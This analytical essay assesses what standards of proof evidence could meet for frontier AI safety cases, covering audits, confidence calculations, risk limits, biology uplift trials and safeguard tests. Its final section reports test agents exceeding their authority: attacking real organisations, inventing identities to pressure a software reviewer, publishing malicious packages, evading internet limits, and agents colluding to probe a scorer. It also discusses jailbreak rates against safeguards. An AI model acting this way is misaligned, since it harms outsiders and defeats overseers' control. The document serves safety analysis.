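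Feakins and colleagues want safety cases to cover earlier decisions too, such as whether to change training methods to limit what the model knows about weapons. They also found a gap in a 2024 template for arguing that a model could not cause serious cyberattacks. It attached evidence to the claim that the model posed no risk of new kinds of attack, but included no argument connecting the two.

Their main criticism is persuasive, because knowing how engineers built a system can justify more confidence than testing alone. But AI developers understand their training methods much less well than aircraft engineers understand wings. A developer that removed papers on dangerous viruses from its training data would still have to test whether the model had learned the same facts from other sources.

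### Grading how thoroughly auditors check

One answer to the complaint about vagueness is to specify how hard the reviewers must look. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for outside audits of developers:

| Level | What auditors do | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Test one system for a few weeks or months, mostly trusting what the company tells them | Abilities that only skilled prompting reveals; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
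| AAL-2 | Spend months reading internal documents, interviewing staff and repeating some of the company's tests | Problems in areas they did not sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Monitor the whole company for years, with full access to its models | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Add surprise inspections and checks on the computing hardware | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

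"Frontier AI Auditing", published in January 2026, recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as a starting point for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced. It describes the top two levels as not yet feasible, but says AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon.

A high level doesn't mean that a model is safe, since an auditor could be very sure that a company's safeguards are terrible. The levels also do more to expose dishonesty than to correct honest mistakes. Auditors with full access could establish that a company ran every test it reported, and still not know whether those tests would reveal a dangerous model.

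### Putting a probability on a safety case

Assurance 2.0, a method by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, lets reviewers attach a probability to a safety case, but only if the case is logically sound. The developer breaks the main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and the developer must refute each one or change the system or the argument. Minor doubts usually remain. The developer records them, and someone has to assess and accept the risk they pose.

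Reviewers using the method also assess how much each piece of evidence adds to their confidence. If they were 90% sure of a claim before a test and 92% sure afterwards, the test added very little, even though their confidence is high.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied the method to the cyberattack template that Feakins and colleagues later criticised. They expanded the claim about new kinds of attack, which nobody can test for in advance, so that the developer relies on detecting such an attack and taking the model offline within seven days. Monitoring must detect the attack within one day, staff must revise the safety case within the next five, and executives must shut the model down within one more.

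Each of these claims depends on some evidence and on an assumption that the evidence is relevant, for example that a shutdown drill resembles a real emergency. Barrett and colleagues assigned invented probabilities to show how the calculation works:

| Claim | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence that the evidence is relevant | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects the attack in one day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
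| Staff revise the safety case in five days | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Executives shut the model down in one day | 80% | 70% | 56% |

They were also 80% confident that no time would be lost between the steps. Multiplying that by the three products gives 17% confidence in the seven-day claim. A more cautious method subtracts the sum of the seven doubts from 100%. Here the doubts add up to 150%, so the method doesn't guarantee any confidence in the claim.

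The calculation can still show where more work would help. One defeater is that attackers have sometimes used new methods for weeks before anyone noticed. If refuting it raised the 60% in the table to 85%, overall confidence would rise from 17% to 25%. Another is that executives might resist shutting down a profitable model. Refuting it would raise the 80% to 90%, but overall confidence only to 20%.

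### How small doubts accumulate

Suppose a safety case has five sub-claims that must all be true, and a reviewer is 95% sure of each. If they are independent, the reviewer's confidence in all five is

0.95^5 ≈ 77%.

If they are not independent, it is at least

1 − (5 × 0.05) = 75%.

This lower bound holds however the sub-claims are related, although Barrett and colleagues list independence among its assumptions. The chance that at least one sub-claim is false can never exceed the sum of their separate chances of being false. Confidence is highest, at 95%, if all five would be true or false together.

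Reaching 95% confidence overall requires about 99% confidence in each of five independent sub-claims, or 99.3% in each of the seven judgements in the cyber example. With 50 sub-claims, each would need 99.9%. Barrett and colleagues doubted that anyone could justify such figures for predictions about hackers or about executives under pressure.

A developer can raise confidence in a claim by finding a second argument for it. If two independent arguments are each 80% likely to be sound, there is a 96% chance that at least one is sound. The gain is smaller if both share a weakness, such as the assumption that testers brought out the model's full capabilities.

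### Is the number worth having?

The usual objection to such a calculation is false precision, similar to Feynman's complaint about NASA's risk estimates. Many practitioners share this worry. In interviews cited by Barrett and colleagues, 13 of 19 interviewees took a negative view of quantitative methods for safety cases, and only one took a positive view. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves put little weight on the absolute figures and recommend using them mainly for comparisons.

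Barrett and colleagues tried to make the guesses more consistent by asking 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to play different experts and revise their estimates over up to five rounds. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than the site's own. The panel then gave seven of the eight defeaters in the cyber template a 62% to 73% chance of holding. Repeating the exercise ten times gave similar answers, but this shows only that the method is repeatable, because 50 copies of one model share the same training and probably many of the same mistakes.

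The final figure can also understate how safe the system is. If monitoring took two days and the revision took four, the first sub-claim would be false, but the developer could still meet the seven-day deadline. A more thorough safety case also tends to score lower, because every extra sub-claim adds some doubt. A regulator that required 95% confidence would therefore tempt developers to merge five precise claims into one vague claim and report 95% confidence in it.

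For these reasons, a minimum score for a whole safety case seems a bad legal standard at present. Asking developers to publish their confidence in each sub-claim would be more useful. Critics could then see that the seven-day promise depends mostly on monitoring, and argue about that.

### Numerical limits on risk

Barrett and colleagues suggest that a developer might do better to put a number in the claim itself, such as "the chance of a cyberattack costing more than X is below Y percent." That percentage would be a risk tolerance, so the developer would still need a standard of proof for showing that the risk is below it.

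*Affirmative safety* proposes that regulators set numerical limits on the probability of serious harms. Its illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for a major biological threat or a widespread loss of control, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that threatens democratic institutions, and 1 in 1,000 for a sudden economic shock. Developers could support their claims with evidence about how a model behaves, how it works internally and how they trained it, and about their own security and emergency planning.

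The proposal doesn't specify a period for these limits. If 1 in 100,000 is the yearly limit for the whole industry, the risk over 50 years is about 1 in 2,000. If it applies to each new model and companies release 100 a year, the risk over 50 years is nearly 5%.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes several advantages of numerical limits. A company that commits to a limit in advance cannot decide what risk is acceptable after seeing its own estimate. It can apply the same limit to cyberattacks and biological weapons, instead of being much stricter about one by accident. It also remains free to find the cheapest way to reduce the risk.

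The main difficulty is that nobody can estimate the risks reliably. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk limits mainly to decide which capabilities are too dangerous, because testers can measure capabilities much more reliably than risks. Suppose a regulator allows a model to add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a successful biological attack, and analysts estimate that 50 groups attempt one each year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success. A model that tripled each group's chance would add 1 in 10,000. The regulator would set the capability limit at that level, and testers would check whether the model reached it.

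But if there were 500 such groups, the same model would add a risk of 1 in 1,000. Intelligence agencies may know more than developers about how many groups there are, and developers know more about what the model can do. Developers also have a commercial reason to assume there are few groups. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and having different people estimate each step of an attack, so that no one assessor can easily steer the result. They think that until the estimates improve, risk limits should inform decisions but not determine them.

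Human extinction would call for a much stricter limit than other disasters. According to Koessler and colleagues, British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. If AI had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone each year, each person's risk would be at the edge of the broadly acceptable range. But the expected toll would be about 8,000 deaths a year, and if the disaster happened, nobody would survive to correct the mistake. Even with a one-in-a-million limit, if an unsound safety case meant certain disaster, a regulator could accept only a one-in-a-million chance that the case was unsound. Barrett and colleagues were sceptical that even 95% confidence could be reached.

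### Formal guarantees

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in the most dangerous systems. OpenAI had its model tested for months, yet users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a behaviour in a model that testers would have almost no chance of finding unless they knew what triggered it.

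"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" proposes an approach with three parts. A safety specification defines in mathematical terms what must not happen. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. Where a full proof is impossible, the verifier may instead establish an upper limit on the probability of harm.

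Suppose an AI controls the heating of a chemical tank. The specification is that the temperature never exceeds 150°C, and the world model contains the heat-flow equations and the possible sensor errors. A proof would cover every sensor reading the world model allows, including combinations no tester would think to try, and would not require anyone to understand how the AI chose its actions.

The proof would not cover a fire in the next building or a worker who filled the tank with the wrong chemical, unless someone had put those possibilities in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the remaining doubt. If the world model has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong at each step, an AI that provably meets its specification for *n* steps will do so in reality with probability at least

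(1 − *ε*)^*n*.

If each step has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the probability of no errors is about 90% over 1,000 steps but only 37% over 10,000. A formal proof may be beyond doubt, but a regulator still has to decide how strong the evidence must be that its world model is accurate.

### Could anyone build the world model?

A common objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. They add that an AI would need an accurate understanding of the world to carry out elaborate plans against humanity, so accurate models must be possible. They also point out that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

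The point about explicit assumptions is the strongest of these. The argument from dangerous AI is weaker, because an AI could succeed with one good plan, while a guarantee has to cover everything that might go wrong. An accurate model inside an AI would also be little use to a regulator who couldn't read it.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a range of things a person might do and proving that the AI is safe for all of them. That would work for a robot that must not hit anyone, since it can slow down whenever a person might step into its path. The method is harder to apply to a chemistry tutor, because a verifier that assumes any student might be planning an attack could reject most useful answers.

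The specification raises similar problems. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice needs a definition of harm and a prediction of what each user will do with the advice. A rule against advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful needs a reliable way to find out what the chatbot believes.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the paper's authors, has proposed training neural networks to find many theories that fit the available data and to estimate how probable each one is. A developer could use these theories to limit the probability of harm from a particular action. Suppose there are three:

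| Theory | Probability that the theory is right | Chance of harm if it is |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 in a million |
| B | 9% | 1 in 1,000 |
| C | 1% | 1 in 5 |

The average chance of harm is about 0.2%, nearly all of it from theory C. A cautious developer might prefer to plan for the worst plausible theory. If "plausible" means at least 5% likely, the worst-case chance of harm is 0.1%, but if the cut-off is 0.5%, it rises to 20%. Choosing the cut-off therefore means choosing a standard of proof. The limit also fails if the network's set of theories doesn't include the true one.

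Engineers have built world models by hand for aircraft and self-driving car controllers, and have proved that some robots will avoid collisions under stated conditions. These systems have far narrower jobs than a chatbot. In 2024, *Affirmative safety* found few formal guarantees of any safety property for frontier models. The best-studied kind proves only that a small change to an input will not change the output, which is little help against an attacker who rewrites the whole request. The formally verified tools that Brundage and colleagues want for AAL-4 audits would show that a company's records are genuine, but not prove that its model behaves safely.

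### Is a standard that nobody can meet a ban?

One of Akash's readers objected that requiring proof of safety beyond a reasonable doubt amounted to a ban. A law that required a formal guarantee for every model above some level of capability would ban those models if no developer could supply one. A limit of 1 in 100,000 on the probability of loss of control could also amount to a ban if the regulator demanded convincing evidence that a model met it.

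Supporters can answer that such a law would leave less capable models legal and would give developers a strong reason to invent better methods. *Affirmative safety* accepts a version of this view, saying that if researchers found a way to build powerful AI with mathematical guarantees, governments might have to forbid building the most capable models any other way.

The standard does amount to a ban, but that doesn't show it is wrong. A legislature could reasonably block a model that might cause an irreversible disaster until someone can show that it won't. It should, however, be open about imposing a ban, because a ban also denies people the model's benefits, and voters can't weigh that loss if legislators present the law as a routine testing requirement.

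A limit that nobody can yet verify could also have milder consequences. Koessler and colleagues suggest that an estimate above the limit might oblige a company to run further tests with outside evaluators, or to notify its board or the regulator, who could have the power to veto the release. The final decision would still rest on judgement, but the company would have to produce an estimate and defend it.

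## Which standards could current evidence on dangerous misuse meet?

A developer can argue in two ways that its model will not help anyone carry out a biological attack or a cyberattack. The first, the inability argument, is that the model is not capable of giving serious help. The second is that the model could help, but safeguards such as refusals, filters and checks on who may use it prevent this. By late 2026 the leading developers had largely stopped making the inability argument about their strongest models, so the public's protection depended mostly on the safeguards.

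### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI models help beginners with this kind of laboratory work. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

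Four of the 77 people with a model (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without one (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant, but the models may still have helped. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without a model and 40.4% with one. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

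Suppose someone had thought beforehand that the models were equally likely to double the odds or to have no effect. A result of four against five is about 2.4 times as likely if the models had no effect as if they doubled the odds, so she should now be about 70% sure that they had none.

The trial's other results suggest that the models helped a little. More people succeeded at growing cells with a model (68.8%) than without one (55.3%), and the model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that a model multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If that uncertainty is roughly lognormal, there is about a 13% chance that the models more than doubled the chance of success at a typical task.

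A regulator using the preponderance standard could therefore accept that mid-2025 models did not double a novice's chances. The same claim would fail under the FDA's old rule for diabetes drugs, which required the upper end of the interval to be below 1.8. At success rates this low, a trial would need roughly 1,700 people to have a 90% chance of meeting that rule, even if the model made no difference.

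### Newer models and better users

Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". The models have improved since, and the participants did not make full use of the ones they had. Two-fifths of the group given models never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

As of October 2026, nobody appeared to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on biology problems solvable at a computer. Those with a model were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did better alone than with a novice using them. These results are compatible with the laboratory trial, because a novice may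 know the right answer and still be unable to keep cells alive for a week.

SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, and the think tank RAND later examined what the models had told the participants in the laboratory trial. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, they found that the models often gave incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. That makes the 2025 result a worse guide to 2026, because a newer model may well give fewer wrong answers, even if it might do little about poor hands-on skill.

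### When a developer cannot rule a danger out

Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI has treated models as crossing a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It also treats a one-off test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to use the model. Anthropic followed a similar rule in 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold for help with dangerous weapons (*System card*, 2025).

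The rule puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims inability, but it doesn't set a standard of proof, because "cannot rule out" could describe a 40% chance or a 1% chance.

OpenAI's cyber ratings are an example of the rule in use. In February 2026, as a precaution, the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with High cyber capability. It kept the later GPT-5.6 models below Critical, the top level, because in its tests they could not carry out complete attacks by themselves. This inability argument relies on failed attempts, which are weak evidence if a test shows only the least a model can do.

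On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for its next model, Astra. It then delayed parts of Astra's development. Twenty-five days later, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the threshold. The model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. It was sensible for OpenAI to act before it had full proof, much as the EPA did on leaded petrol. However, one correct precaution can't show how often such precautions are unnecessary.

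Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the work of the rare experts a group would need to develop a new one. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 placed the model above CB-1 and, "with some uncertainty", below CB-2. Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about Claude Opus 5.5 later that month.

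| Finding | Standard of proof it implies |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex treated as High in cyber | A real possibility of danger is enough |
| GPT-6 Astra might be Critical in cyber (7 August) | A real possibility of danger is enough |
| GPT-6 Astra is Critical in cyber (1 September) | Danger is at least more likely than not |
| Mythos 5.1 has reached CB-1 | Danger is at least more likely than not |
| Mythos 5.1 has not reached CB-2 | Inability is more likely than not, perhaps no more |

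The finding in the last row is the least cautious. In its June card for an earlier model, *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic had called the same finding "a much less clear judgment" than before. A company that strictly followed the "cannot rule out" rule might have treated both models as CB-2.

In November, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 by having teams use it in two research exercises. In each, at least 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, but the graders never gave a report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes these results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model fell short of CB-2 but asked what higher score would have changed the conclusion. His question matters because Anthropic sets the threshold itself and revised it in 2026, as its *Risk Report* (2026) shows. Unless the score that would count as crossing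 the threshold is chosen in advance, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic found the model incapable or decided to keep waiting.

### A dozen runs can refute an inability claim

The British government's AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Its researchers predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, succeeded in all 12 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. One of Astra's attempts took little over five hours and cost about $50.

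If the attempts were independent, 12 successes out of 12 give 95% confidence that the model would succeed more than 78% of the time. So few attempts can be enough to prove danger because the danger is common.

The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests with the cyber safeguards turned off, so they provide evidence only about capability. The test network was also smaller than a real company's and had no security staff watching it, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*. Models still failed some tests by the security firm Irregular, where none defeated a fully protected target and the 15 hardest challenges stayed unsolved, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). But a model that can break into ordinary companies already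 gives a criminal serious help.

### How well do the safeguards work?

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get past a model's refusals and obtain help with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), tests of this kind cover only the model's own refusals, and the public version has further protections such as filters. Attacks on the complete system should therefore succeed less than 8.5% of the time, but the tests don't show how much less.

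Independent testers have found large differences between models. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology requests, while the best models refused over 90%. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version of Astra with the outer filters turned off rarely refused on one of its tests, but that a version OpenAI supplied later refused every time. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout. This is good evidence for having several layers of protection and for letting outsiders test them one at a time.

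The same model can be much safer or more dangerous depending on who can use it. GPT-Rosalind-6, which OpenAI offers only to approved life-science organisations, is GPT-6 Astra with looser limits. It refused 9.4% of questions on a test of risky biological knowledge, compared with 29.2% for Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). A safety case for Rosalind must rely partly on OpenAI's checks of its customers, which no test of the model can measure.

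Safeguards also change after the tests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 then produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic said that its safeguards were equally robust. That may be true, since most of the lost blocks could have been false alarms, but a count of blocks can't show whether the safeguards raised fewer false alarms or missed more attacks.

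SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) points out that a model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days, even without an announced change, though most of the models SecureBio followed for a month were steady. The test has 542 prompts, some dangerous and some harmless. If a model handled all of them correctly, we could be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1 in 180, but only for prompts like those.

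Evidence from real users is harder to interpret. In September, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). So its monitoring catches some misuse, but nobody outside the company knows what share, and the company may not know either.

### Attackers who adapt

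The zero-failure formula assumes that test requests are a random sample of the requests the model will face. Suppose a safeguard fails on one request in a million. It would pass all 2,995 random tests 99.7% of the time, and the formula would then correctly give 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000 random requests.

An attacker changes his request after each refusal and learns from other people's successes, so his requests aren't random. Once he finds one that works, he can reuse it until the developer notices. The safeguard's failure rate against him might then be close to 100%, even though the same safeguard passed the test. His chance of success depends on his skill and patience as well as on the safeguard.

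OpenAI partly allows for this with automated attackers that adjust their approach as they go. When an attacker has several attempts, the model gets credit only if it withholds dangerous help every time. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, though, and persistent attackers run a risk that this calculation leaves out, because a developer can suspend an account after a few suspicious requests.

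The UK institute's Frontier AI Trends Report, from December 2025, states that its experts had found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. But one newer system took them more than seven hours, compared with ten minutes for an earlier one.

A developer could get a more useful bound by counting attackers instead of requests. It could hire 59 teams, keep them from sharing ideas, and give each the same number of weeks. If every team failed, the developer would have 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of such teams would succeed. The claim would cover only attackers no more skilled or patient than the teams, but a regulator could at least judge whether that limit was realistic. None of the results above gives a bound of this kind.

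### Grading the two claims

The grades below are editorial judgements, not findings by a regulator or a developer. Both claims concern the strongest models of late 2026, but the second is limited to those models running on their developers' own servers with the safeguards on.

| Standard | The model gives no serious help | Safeguards stop serious help |
|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | Not met. OpenAI rates its model Critical in cyber, and Anthropic says its own could help make known weapons. | Met for a beginner with a few days to spare. Not met for a skilled team with months, because experts got past every earlier system they tested. |
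| Reasonable assurance | Not met, for the same reasons. | Not met yet. No technical rules say how large a margin the safeguards need, and developers alter them after testing. |
| Reasonable certainty of no harm | Not met. The evidence shows a capability for harm, not a safe level of exposure. | Not met. A hundredfold margin, as for pesticides, would require safeguards that withstood 100 times the effort of any likely attacker. |
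| 95/95-type bound | Not met. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the test network in 12 attempts out of 12. | Achievable for a fixed set of requests. Not met for attackers who adapt. |
| Numerical limit on catastrophe | Not met. The known capabilities make a low estimate impossible to defend without counting the safeguards. | Not met. The estimate depends on how many attackers exist and on failures too rare to test for. |

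Narrower inability claims would do better. The claim that mid-2025 models did not double a novice's success in the laboratory is more likely true than not, but the trial's interval is too wide for it to meet any stricter standard. The claim that Mythos 5.2 cannot replace the experts needed for a new weapon also seems more likely true than not. It falls short of reasonable assurance because Anthropic doesn't specify in its published reasons what result would have refuted it.

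Reasonable assurance is the hardest grade to settle for the safeguards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission found reasonable assurance at Oyster Creek although nobody had measured the whole steel shell, and supporters could cite that as a precedent. OpenAI says it believes that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it has several layers of protection and outside tests to support that belief. But the engineers at Oyster Creek had a required thickness, a measured margin and an upper limit on how fast the steel could corrode. AI safeguards also face attackers who search for the weakest point, which corrosion does not do. At present the developer both supplies the evidence and decides what is sufficient. A regulator could reach reasonable assurance about an AI safeguard once it had set a required level of resistance and a margin above it.

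Under developers' own rules, a small doubt about whether a model lacks a dangerous capability can also be enough to trigger stronger safeguards, but the company then needs only its own judgement that those safeguards are sufficient. If that judgement is lenient, the earlier caution gives limited protection. Barrett and colleagues' method of stating confidence in each part of a safety case would at least make the judgement visible.

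The numerical standard is out of reach for the simpler reason that it would require too many tests. *Affirmative safety* suggests a yearly risk limit of 1 in 100,000 for a major biological threat. Suppose ten capable groups try to misuse a model each year, and any group that gets past the safeguards has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk would stay below the limit only if the safeguards failed against at most one group in 10,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would require 29,956 independent teams to attack the safeguards and all fail.

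## Which standards could current evidence on loss of control meet?

A model can also do harm when nobody is trying to misuse it, for example by taking a step nobody allowed while doing an ordinary task. The safety claim here is that a model will stay within what its developer and users have authorised. Loss of control means it acts outside those limits in ways they cannot reliably stop. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute each disclosed that models under test had attacked, or tried to attack, real outsiders.

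### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise on simulated networks 122 times, using seven models. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test machine. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that in ten of the runs an agent (a model working by itself over many steps) had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the reviewer. The reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

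Ten runs in 122 is 8.2%. The exact 95% binomial interval goes from 4.0% to 14.6%. That average combines models with very different records:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 10.0% to 36.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 0.1% to 14.9% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% to 8.0% |

A 95/95 criterion would require 59 runs without a failure, or 93 runs with one failure. Mythos 5 fails it because the lower end of the interval for its failure rate is above 5%. The other six models had too few runs to tell whether they meet it.

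The real uncertainty is wider than the table shows, because the interval is calculated for independent runs and these runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous hacking. Ordinary customers' versions have those filters, so the rates are weak evidence of how those versions would behave. AISI had also allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools. Without internet access, the agents could not have reached anyone, but a clean result would then have been evidence that the barrier worked rather than that the model behaved well.

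The agents' instructions were also incomplete. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and some systems they could not, but did not explain what they could do on the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents also broke the limits in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly. A person hired to test a network would not need a written rule against deceiving strangers, so the prompt is only a partial excuse.

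A week earlier, AISI had reported milder versions of this behaviour in its cyber evaluations, where every model it tested sometimes attempted out-of-scope or prohibited actions. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 12.6%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

### Is GPT-6 Astra better or worse than its predecessor?

AISI later tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, again without the cyber classifiers. AISI was looking for unrequested supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

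OpenAI's own test gave the opposite ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Socket, a security company, has a commercial interest in the subject, but it is quoting OpenAI's figures.

Both results could be correct, because a model may stay within a clearly marked boundary and still take a shortcut where the boundary is vague. A regulator could use either result to support a claim about one kind of task, but not a claim that Astra generally stays within its limits. A rate of 0% is also weak evidence without the number of trials.

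### What the companies' own models did

The largest incident was the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to understand how the test's scorer worked. The delay matters for loss of control because OpenAI could not have stopped an attack it did not know its agents were making.

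Anthropic found four incidents, involving seven test runs, in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The developer's instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. The outcomes varied:

- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database.
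- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, assumed that it was part of the exercise, and attacked it.
- An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it worked out that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

OpenAI had another incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes a rule under which OpenAI halts a flagged process unless staff confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule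 already applied to this run, OpenAI stopped it about two hours late even though the monitor had worked.

### How does an incident count against an earlier claim?

A claim about how often a model exceeds its authority can survive several counterexamples, unlike a claim that it never does. Suppose a developer had claimed that unsanctioned action would occur in at most 1 run in 1,000 under AISI's conditions. If that were true and the runs were independent, the chance of ten or more such runs in 122 would be less than one in a quadrillion. The developer could argue that the nine Mythos 5 runs were really one event, because later agents built on what the first had left. But even if the GPT-5.6 Sol run is the only other event, the chance of at least two events is about 0.7%, so the claim would still be hard to defend.

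If a developer's claim was about the public product and depends on its usual safeguards, the developer can fairly reply that the incident happened in a test without them. But the incident still weakens the evidence that the model itself behaves well. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits of Mythos 5 did not lead it to expect misbehaviour this severe, so a good result from a similar audit of another model now deserves less weight.

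Incidents are also hard to convert into rates. After finding the fourth case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million. But in a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, the same model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The first figure includes many runs in which the model presumably had no reason or opportunity to break out, while the second comes from a situation that had already gone wrong once. A regulator would need the rate in the setting it was approving, which could be anywhere between these two figures.

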